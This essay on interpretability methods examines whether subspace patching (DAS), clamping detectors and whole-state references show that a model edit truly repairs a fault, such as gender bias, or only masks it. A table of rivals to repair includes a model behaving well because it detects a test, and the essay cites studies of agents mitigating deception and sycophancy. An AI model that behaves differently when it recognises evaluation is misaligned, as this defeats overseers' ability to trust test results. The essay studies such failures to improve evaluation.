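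But rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a remainder that also points along (0, 2, 1), so it passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as unit 3. Neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction here, because the network has only one output and so all remainders lie along the same direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the remainders of different directions can differ. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov's code also rescales them. If so, the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent does not come from using a shorter vector.

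### How much did the MLP direction do?

Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS found anything in the MLP. They judge a direction by how often patching it produces the predicted answer, and their other work reached about 85 per cent. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 predict the repeated name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, on a task where the unpatched model was right 91.6 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that DAS found no relevant structure, which is the correct result for an MLP that plays no part in the task. Their replication gave 4 per cent for the MLP and 70 per cent for the residual stream.

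They argue that the logit measure exaggerates such effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, F is about 50 per cent, although the model gives the same answer with almost the same confidence. The warning is sound, but GPT-2 did not start near a tie. On a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.5, a 46.7 per cent decrease leaves about 1.9, which lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

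Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit measure because several components together carry the position signal, so changing only one may not alter the answer. The direction can therefore have a sizeable influence on the model's preference and still rarely change its prediction. It might have misled a researcher who ranked places in the model by their effect on logits, but would not have misled one who required a high rate of changed predictions.

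The factual experiment is easier to criticize because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce the answer from the other prompt, and that many directions could do so without representing anything general about locations. They would instead train on many facts and test on others. Their criticism weakens the experiment as evidence that DAS misleads careful users. It is less reassuring about fact editing, because ROME also optimizes its new value to produce one answer for one subject.

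### Rotating the hidden layer

The most basic objection concerns which directions count as the real ones. Makelov and colleagues had raised it themselves in their original paper. The network's three hidden units are one set of coordinates for its hidden state, but rotated coordinates describe the same state equally well:

| Direction | Value for input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 0, 0) | x | 0 | Disconnected |
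| Original: (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| Original: (0, 0, 1) | x | 1 | Carries the signal |
| Rotated: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 | Carries the signal |
| Rotated: (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 | Disconnected |
| Rotated: (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 | Dormant |

In the rotated coordinates, the "illusory" direction receives the input and passes it on, since √2 times x/√2 is x. The original unit 3 is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Both descriptions give the same output for every input, so we cannot tell from normal behaviour which is right.

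Wu and colleagues use another rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. Two directions then each contribute x to the output, and a third cancels one of them. In their view, the same network can be correctly described in more than one way.

GPT-2's MLP might likewise contain two subspaces that both carry name order but normally cancel out. Copying the whole MLP would then have no effect, while patching along only one of them would, because the two would no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely. The cancellation would have to be almost exact, and they argue it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating heads. The random MLP also contained such a direction without having learned to cancel anything. The experiments on self-repair did find that layers and neurons often work against each other in normal runs, but the cancellation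 was only partial.

Makelov and colleagues respond to the rotation by pointing out that a real transformer has natural boundaries between its components. To make the MLP direction look like the normal carrier of the signal, someone would have to choose coordinates that mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. Heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work, so a description that mixes them would probably be more complicated. Makelov and colleagues recognize that this is a reason to prefer one description but does not prove the other false, and they admit that they have no general definition of a true mechanistic explanation.

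### What the two sides still disagree about

Both groups found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries name order and that the MLP in that layer contributes little. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The two groups still disagree about how to interpret an effect that a patch can produce but normal inputs do not. Makelov and colleagues think it reveals little about how the model does the task. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure".

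Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, still treat this as a matter of interpretation. They also observe that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, has a larger effect than copying the entire stream (140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent). A direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation without being illusory in the original sense, which depends on how the effect arises.

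### What this means for someone editing a model

An editor can ask how the edited model will behave later without deciding which description is true. Suppose the three-unit network's fault is that it copies its input, and the editor wants it to output 0 instead. Ablating either unit 3 or the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives an output of 0 for every input. For an input of 4, ablating the direction changes the hidden state from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4). The output is then −4 + 4 = 0, because unit 2 now contributes −4, which cancels the 4 that unit 3 still passes on.

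No test on the network's inputs can distinguish these edits. But suppose someone later retrains the network and the weight into unit 1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Before the edit, this change would have had no effect on the output. After the second edit, an input of 4 gives a hidden state of (2, 0, 4), which the ablation turns into (1, −1, 4). The output is then 2, so half of the fault has returned. With unit 3 ablated instead, the output is still 0.

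The rotated description has a counterpart to this. If the input weights changed from (1, 0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0.5), ablating unit 3 would let half of the input through, while ablating the mixed direction would still block all of it. But this requires three weights to change together in fixed proportions, whereas changing one weight is enough to undo the ablation of the mixed direction. The choice of units therefore matters in practice to an editor because it affects which later changes are likely to bring the fault back.

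A similar problem could arise in a hiring model. An editor might use DAS to find a direction in an MLP that switches the effect of an applicant's gender, and then ablate it. If the gap between men and women closes, the MLP may have stopped contributing to the bias, or it may have started producing a signal that cancels a bias arising elsewhere. In the second case, the edit only hides the bias, and it relies on activity that previously had no effect on the model's output. Little in ordinary training would preserve that activity, and new kinds of input may alter it.

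Makelov and colleagues recommend running methods such as DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking what a direction does inside the model as well as its effect on the output. At a given token, every component's contribution passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also argues that its patches are safer because the method chooses subspaces to be as independent of each other as possible, rather than to have the largest effect.

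This advice is about finding a mechanism, but an editor who uses ROME still has to change an MLP. The editor can use a direction in the residual stream to find the components that write to it. In the name task, tracing the direction back led to four attention heads, which would be better candidates for an edit than the MLP.

No one has established how often edits meant to make models safer work through a route the model does not normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through such a route and leave the model's usual route in place. Their experiments covered patches in models without chat training, so the warning is untested for ablation, steering and the chat models that developers release.

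## Can these false successes be detected?

Makelov and colleagues could tell that the MLP direction in GPT-2 was misleading because other researchers had already mapped the circuit for the name task. Someone editing a chat model has no such map, so they need a test that works without one. The obvious test is whether the patched state resembles states the model reaches without patching.

### States that no ordinary input produces

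In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues show that patching often puts a model in a state that no ordinary input would produce, which they call a divergent representation. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes always contains the result of such a copy. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods produced divergence in language models of seven to eight billion parameters: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS.

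Divergence is often harmless. The state may move in a direction that doesn't affect later computations, or a later layer may respond only to whether a number is positive, so that changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. The patch can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Whether that matters depends on the claim, because someone who only wants to control the output may not care how it is produced.

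Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), which feed three hidden units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Any negative result becomes zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. The patch adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

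| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is zero on all four natural states.

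One proposed safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states and check whether the effect survives. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is zero, so the first success disappears. The second success disappears too, although it came through unit 1, which class A does use. Losing the effect is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the effect came through a hidden pathway.

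A hidden pathway can also cause problems that don't show up during testing. In an extended version of the network, a number from the context can produce a third answer, C. After the first patch, the network answers A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, it answers C only when the number is above 1.25. A tester who tried only numbers below 0.75 would find nothing wrong.

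Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to avoid divergence. For each training patch, they average natural states that have the properties the patched state is supposed to have. They then add a penalty for the patched state's distance from that average:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance penalty

With a small ε, patched states in a seven-billion-parameter model moved closer to natural ones without loss of accuracy. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty restricted to the directions that matter for the output also made DAS work better on classes left out of its training. But the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike and, according to the paper, can't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

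### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

To score a detector, researchers need to know which patches succeeded for the wrong reason, and in an ordinary network they don't. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

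Each planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP along a direction u and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4 and b is 4.3, the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model behaves as before. A patch that pushes u·x to 5 makes the unit output 0.7, which affects the answer.

Liu and Chen varied how the planted units influence the answer. Some were new units that wrote to the output, while others drove either one existing neuron or 64. The hardest kind to detect drove 128 existing neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual. To label a successful patch, they switched the planted units off and ran the patch again. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. In all, they ran 1,405,500 interventions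 in 928 configurations.

They measured detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score genuine successes higher.

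Distance from natural states was a poor detector. Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. The wrong-mechanism successes on the pronoun task were thus closer to natural states than the genuine ones, probably because a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

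This result partly reflects the design of the pathways. A push of one standard deviation beyond the threshold was enough to change the difference between the two answers' logits by about 3. Natural hidden pathways might need larger pushes, which would be easier to detect with a distance measure. Even so, the experiment shows that keeping a patched state close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues propose, doesn't ensure that the patch uses the model's own mechanism.

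### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen had more success by examining what a patch does further on in the network. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer and its margin D, the lead of its logit over the other answer's.
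3. Apply the same patch again, but force every later neuron to stay within the range recorded for that answer. Note the new margin D′.
4. Compute (D − D′) / D₀, where D₀ is a typical margin on natural prompts, and count negative results as zero.

Suppose the patched model favors "she" by a margin of 4, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and D₀ is 3. The score is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, which means that unusual activity supplied as much support for "she" as the model normally has in total. If the patch changed only directions that have no effect on later layers, clamping doesn't change the margin and the score is zero.

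Another variant first moves each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural examples. This can detect unusual combinations of values that are each normal by themselves. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance from fitted surface | Clamping | Surface, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
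| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, each in its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. At least for new units, these scores are less impressive than they look, because a new unit's natural range is zero. Clamping therefore switches the unit off, which is nearly the same operation Liu and Chen used to decide which successes were genuine. They describe every pathway that shows up in single neurons as a sanity check and the last row as the informative test.

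In the last row, clamping alone scored 0.94 on the verb task in GPT-2 but between 0.39 and 0.70 on both tasks in the three larger models. The fitted surface raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. It scored 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task, where no other detector did reliably better than guessing.

Single results also need caution. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. The ranges in the table should be steadier because they are based on averages, most of them over ten or more configurations.

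### Training finds the planted pathways

DAS often used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when a pathway was visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes got more than half their margin from it. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the model's own mechanism if an easier pathway is available.

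Liu and Chen then added a penalty to DAS for unusual activity in the later layers, rather than for unusual patched states. They tested it on GPT-2 with the pronoun task and the same visible pathways. The share of successes that depended mainly on the planted pathway fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The overall success rate fell much less, from between 94 and 98 per cent to between 87 and 89 per cent.

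The penalty worked only when DAS had a genuine mechanism to use. In another version of the experiment, DAS could not use the 32 directions along which the state varied most or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. It then succeeded less often with the penalty than without it, but 92 to 100 per cent of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathway. The penalty could fail in the same way if an editor confines an edit to a part of the model that lacks the genuine mechanism.

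### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied clamping to models without planted pathways, treating a success as suspect if its score was above 1. With full patching, patching by average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspect. Restricted DAS, which excludes some of the most variable directions from the search, gave similar results. With one such direction excluded in Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded in about 24 to 33 per cent of attempts, depending on the task, and none of those 2,232 successes was suspect.

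In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, roughly 30 per cent of restricted DAS's successes on the verb task were suspect (49 of 154 with one direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On the pronoun task, 10 of 71 were suspect with one direction excluded and 8 of 69 with four. All these cases occurred at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS had only 2 suspect successes out of 808. In the restricted DAS cases, the patch had pushed neurons that are active in normal runs outside their usual range.

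Liu and Chen call these cases candidates. They can't switch off a natural pathway to check, and clamping can exaggerate how much a patch depends on unusual activity if later components respond to the clamp. The cases are also rare in absolute terms, because restricted DAS succeeded in only about 6 per cent of attempts on this task.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that show up in single neurons. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that showed up in single neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every neuron stayed within range. A model could rely heavily on combinations of in-range neurons, and the check could miss them. The method also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention.

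### Can a part do more than the whole?

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare a patch's effect with the effect the model's own signal can have at the same place. Many studies report that patching along a learned direction changes the output more than copying the whole state does. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. Researchers have often taken such a result as a sign that DAS isolated the feature cleanly.

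Copying the whole state makes a good reference because it involves no training and transfers exactly what the model computed at that place. The effect of copying the last state before the output is known exactly. The output depends only on this state, so copying it has the same effect as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T, and measure it as the change in the log odds between the two answers.

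To see how a part can exceed the whole, let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states and w the gradient, which gives how strongly the output responds to a small push in each direction. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

If several mutually perpendicular directions span the whole space, their effects add up to w·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed w·Δ only if the effects of the others add up to less than zero.

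Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1):

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.21 |
| Direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.21 |

The two inputs differ only in the first number, but a patch along (0.924, 0.383) also raises the second by 0.354. Copying the rest of the state would cancel that increase. The extra 0.21 comes from a change that never occurs between these two inputs, so it doesn't mean that the direction represents the feature better. With w = (0, 1), copying the whole state would not change the output, but patching along a direction halfway between Δ and w would change it by 0.5. That direction mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as Makelov and colleagues described.

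If all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the gradient. At 45 degrees this gives 1.21, as in the table. In tasks with two fixed answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, which gives 3.3. A method that looks for the largest effect can therefore overshoot by a wide margin.

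### The effect of the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that falls whenever the wanted answer becomes more probable. This loss keeps rewarding a stronger effect even after the patch has matched the effect of replacing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this in fourteen models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, the typical effect of DAS ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. On one task, judging film reviews, it ranged from 2.0T to 4.8T across the six smallest models.

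They then changed only the loss, training DAS from the same initial directions to bring the effect of each patch as close as possible to T. The resulting effects were typically within 3 per cent of T, so most of the excess had come from the objective rather than the model's own signal.

They compared DAS with whole-state copying at 18,221 places inside the six smallest models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no detectable positive effect, even with help from another part of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

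Aiming for T didn't solve the problem here, because one place in the network normally supplies only part of T. The median excess was 0.09T, compared with 0.11T for cross-entropy. When the target was instead the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, DAS came close to it.

Much of the excess depended on changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their unpatched values, 58 per cent of the excess disappeared, but whole-state copying kept 90 per cent of its effect. A learned direction can make a later head attend to a position that would otherwise get little weight. Clamping only MLP neurons could leave this effect undetected, so an editor has reason to hold attention fixed as well.

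### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside a whole-state reference:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Also measure how much this place adds when the patch covers one other part of the same layer. Choose between the two on the training pairs, by which is larger there, and report the result on test pairs with its uncertainty.
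2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", using a patch from a review with the opposite sentiment. All effects are given as multiples of T.

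| Place | Learned direction | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The reference changes which place looks more important, from "cherished" in layer 10 to "sweet" in layer 8. When attention is held fixed, nearly all of the learned effect at "cherished" disappears, but none of the effect at the last state does, because no attention layer follows it.

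The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can pass a direction that works in the wrong way. In the three-unit network of the previous section, patching the mixed direction has the same effect as copying the whole hidden state, so the ratio is exactly 1 even though the patch works through the dormant unit. The MLP direction in GPT-2 would probably fail the check, because copying the whole MLP did not reduce the logit difference.

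Whole-state copying also measures only a net effect, so it misses two signals that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output anyway. That is enough for describing the model's normal behaviour, but an edit may delete one of the signals and let the other affect the output, as happens with the opposing components found in studies of self-repair.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

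The rotation that DAS learns is a linear map. A non-linear map, which can also bend and stretch the space, would be more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, one of which is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the hidden state and calculate whatever the algorithm would, so the researcher would attribute to the network a calculation that the map performs.

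They confirmed this on untrained language models with random weights. On the name task, their maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy, which means every patch produced the answer that the proposed algorithm predicted. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents a match this extreme, but it isn't enough by itself, because the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured needs only one linear direction. A linear map may also miss features that models represent non-linearly, and evidence is growing that such features exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

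A researcher can at least repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, much as Makelov and colleagues did with a single MLP. Comparing accuracy at a fixed level of map complexity may also be more useful than comparing accuracy alone, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as the Pythia models' training progressed.

### From temporary patches to permanent edits

The evidence for these checks is uneven. The papers by Grant and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues have appeared at major machine-learning conferences. Those by Tanyel and Ayvaz and by Liu and Chen are recent preprints, and other groups have had little time to replicate them. A proof-checking program has verified the first-order mathematics of Tanyel and Ayvaz, so their measurements most need replication. Liu and Chen first reported results for GPT-2 alone and later found much the same pattern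 in three larger models, but this was not an independent replication.

These experiments also used temporary patches, so their numbers don't apply to permanent edits. There is also little evidence on chat models. Liu and Chen found 0 suspect successes out of 591 in a small Qwen model and 1 out of 599 in its chat version. They used plain text instead of chat-formatted prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how chat models behave in normal use.

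The connection is closest for rank-one edits, which are the permanent counterparts of patches along one direction in an MLP. On the input it was designed for, such an edit has the same effect as the patch, including any excess. These checks don't measure its effect on other inputs.

The reasoning about objectives should apply beyond what was measured. Training an edit to make biased answers as rare as possible favors the largest effect, whichever route produces it. Directions calculated as the difference between two group averages are less exposed to this problem because nobody trains them to change the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz, whose measurements left out the name task, found that patching such directions had 0.88 times the effect of copying the whole state, summed over all places. The misalignment direction that Drake and Eberstadt ablated was of this type, but they did not patch it.

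An editor could adapt the whole-state reference to a hiring model that favours men by 20 points. Before editing, the editor copies the whole output of a suspected MLP from an application with a man's name into the same application with a woman's name. Suppose this closes the gap by 1 point, but ablating a learned direction in the MLP closes it by 18. The ablation is then probably doing more than removing the MLP's usual contribution. However, later components could also have compensated for the copied output, making the 1-point figure too small, so the editor should repeat the copy with those components held fixed before rejecting the edit.

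Clamping could serve a similar purpose. The editor would record the range of each later neuron's activity in the unedited model, separately for accepted and rejected applications, then hold the edited model's neurons within the ranges for the decision it reaches. If the gap between men and women reopens, the edit depends on activity outside those ranges. This would be a reason to suspect a mask, but not proof, because a genuine repair might also produce values that the biased model never reached. Liu and Chen did not test clamping on permanent edits, so an editor would first have to try it on a model with a planted bias and a known repair.

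## What evidence should count before an edited model is trusted?

Passing a test is evidence of a repair only to the extent that an edit that merely hid the fault would fail the test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) states the general rule for statistics that data are evidence for a hypothesis only if the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that an edit is as likely to be a mask as a repair, and that 95 per cent of repairs and 90 per cent of masks would pass a list of paraphrased prompts. After a pass, the probability of repair is

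0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

Now suppose that 90 per cent of repairs and 20 per cent of masks would pass a retraining test. A pass on that test gives

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82

The retraining test wrongly rejects one real repair in ten, twice as many as the paraphrase test, but passing it is much stronger evidence that an edit fixed the cause. Real repairs pass the retraining test 4.5 times as often as edits that only hide the fault, compared with 1.06 times as often for the paraphrase test.

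Mayo would object to this calculation because she argues that such ratios, known as Bayes factors, can make a badly tested claim look well supported. They compare only two hypotheses, which may not cover all the possibilities, and they don't account for how someone selected the result. Both problems arise with edits, because "mask" covers several different failures and editors often choose an edit using the same tests they later cite in its favour.

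### Six rivals to repair

An edit can pass a test in at least six ways without fixing the cause of the fault. The table lists each one with a test that can detect it.

| Rival explanation | Test that separates it from repair | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: the edit works only on inputs like those used to make it | Different kinds of input, such as misleading prefixes, negated questions and consequences of the edit | Kinds of input that nobody thought to include |
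| Wrong location: the edit overrides the fault downstream of its source | The same retraining for this edit and for equally well-optimized edits at random places | Other kinds of retraining, which might bring back more of the fault |
| Borrowed route: the edit works through activity that the model normally ignores | Clamping later neurons to their usual ranges, and comparing the effect with that of copying the whole state | Unusual combinations of normal values, and signals that cancel |
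| Compensation: other components restore part of what the edit removed | Measuring the remaining fault, then ablating the later components whose contribution changed | Backups that act only on untested inputs |
| Broad damage: the fault has gone because the model lost a wider ability | Tests of unrelated skills, and random changes of matched size | Skills that the tests do not require |
| Test recognition: the model behaves well because it has detected a test | Suppressing test recognition in both the original and the edited model | Recognition that the steering does not reach |

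Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an edit has a 40 per cent chance of being a repair and a 10 per cent chance of fitting each of six rival explanations. One rival is that the edit is narrow. A test with new kinds of input passes only 5 per cent of narrow edits, but 90 per cent of all others. Passing it raises the probability of repair from 40 to 44 per cent. More tests of the same kind would add almost nothing, because they don't help rule out the other five rivals. Passing one equally good test for each rival would raise the probability to 92 per cent. If blind spots made each test pass 30 per cent of the edits it should catch, instead of 5, the probability would rise only to 67 per cent.

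A control can also fail to rule out the rival explanation that matters. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model that explains its answer reuses the information that produced the answer. The models saw multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. With this sentence, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then found a direction in one model that encoded which option the sentence had named. Intervening on that direction during the explanation had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry.

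Eftekharizadeh also ran the same fitting procedure with shuffled labels, so that the resulting direction could not represent the named option. This direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. An editor who ablates a gender direction should therefore compare it with a direction fitted to shuffled gender labels, as well as with a random one. The editor should also measure how far each ablation moves the activations, because Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length can produce edits of unequal size, which weakened the one result in the study that passed its control.

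### How much can repeated tests add?

If repairs passed each of two independent tests 90 per cent of the time, and masks passed each 20 per cent of the time, passing both would raise the probability of repair from 50 to 95 per cent. Similar tests add much less. Suppose the second test is a reworded version of the first, and 98 per cent of the repairs and 80 per cent of the masks that passed the first also pass the second. The second pass then raises the probability only from 82 to 85 per cent. Tests tend to overlap like this when they share a template, an author or a source of text.

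The number of prompts in a test also limits what it can show. A model that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 of 300 independent trials. A perfect score on 300 trials therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 per cent. In a service with a million relevant requests a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

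If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the tester has in effect run only ten trials. A perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

This calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the inputs that matter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes that evaluators often average the scores on a set of questions without making clear what kind of accuracy they are estimating. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's publication AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which describes a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers a wider population of similar questions. A claim that an edit fixed the fault goes beyond both, because it includes inputs unlike any in the test.

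### Tests that helped to choose the edit

Suppose an editor tries 20 edits, all of them masks, on a test that 20 per cent of masks pass. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one edit passes is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. An editor who reports only the successful edit will almost always have one to report, even though none of the 20 is a repair. The ratio of 4.5 does not account for this, which is Mayo's point about selection.

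Picking the best of many methods by score also inflates the winner's score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The agents retrained whole models instead of editing chosen components, but the statistical problem is the same. The best result for each fault was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. If all 150 methods had a true score of 50 and measurement error had a standard deviation of 4, the highest measured score would typically be above 60.

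The usual remedy is to hold some tests back. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. Once they had used it to decide which of the leading methods to examine further, they treated it as part of the selection process. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which a simulated user talks to the model over several turns. The methods reduced almost every fault in these audits too. When the agents had worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize.

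Eftekharizadeh's stricter rules required experimenters to fix every control and decision rule before anyone saw the final test data, and to analyze those data only once. If a method failed the test, they could not try another on the same data, because one success after many attempts is weak evidence.

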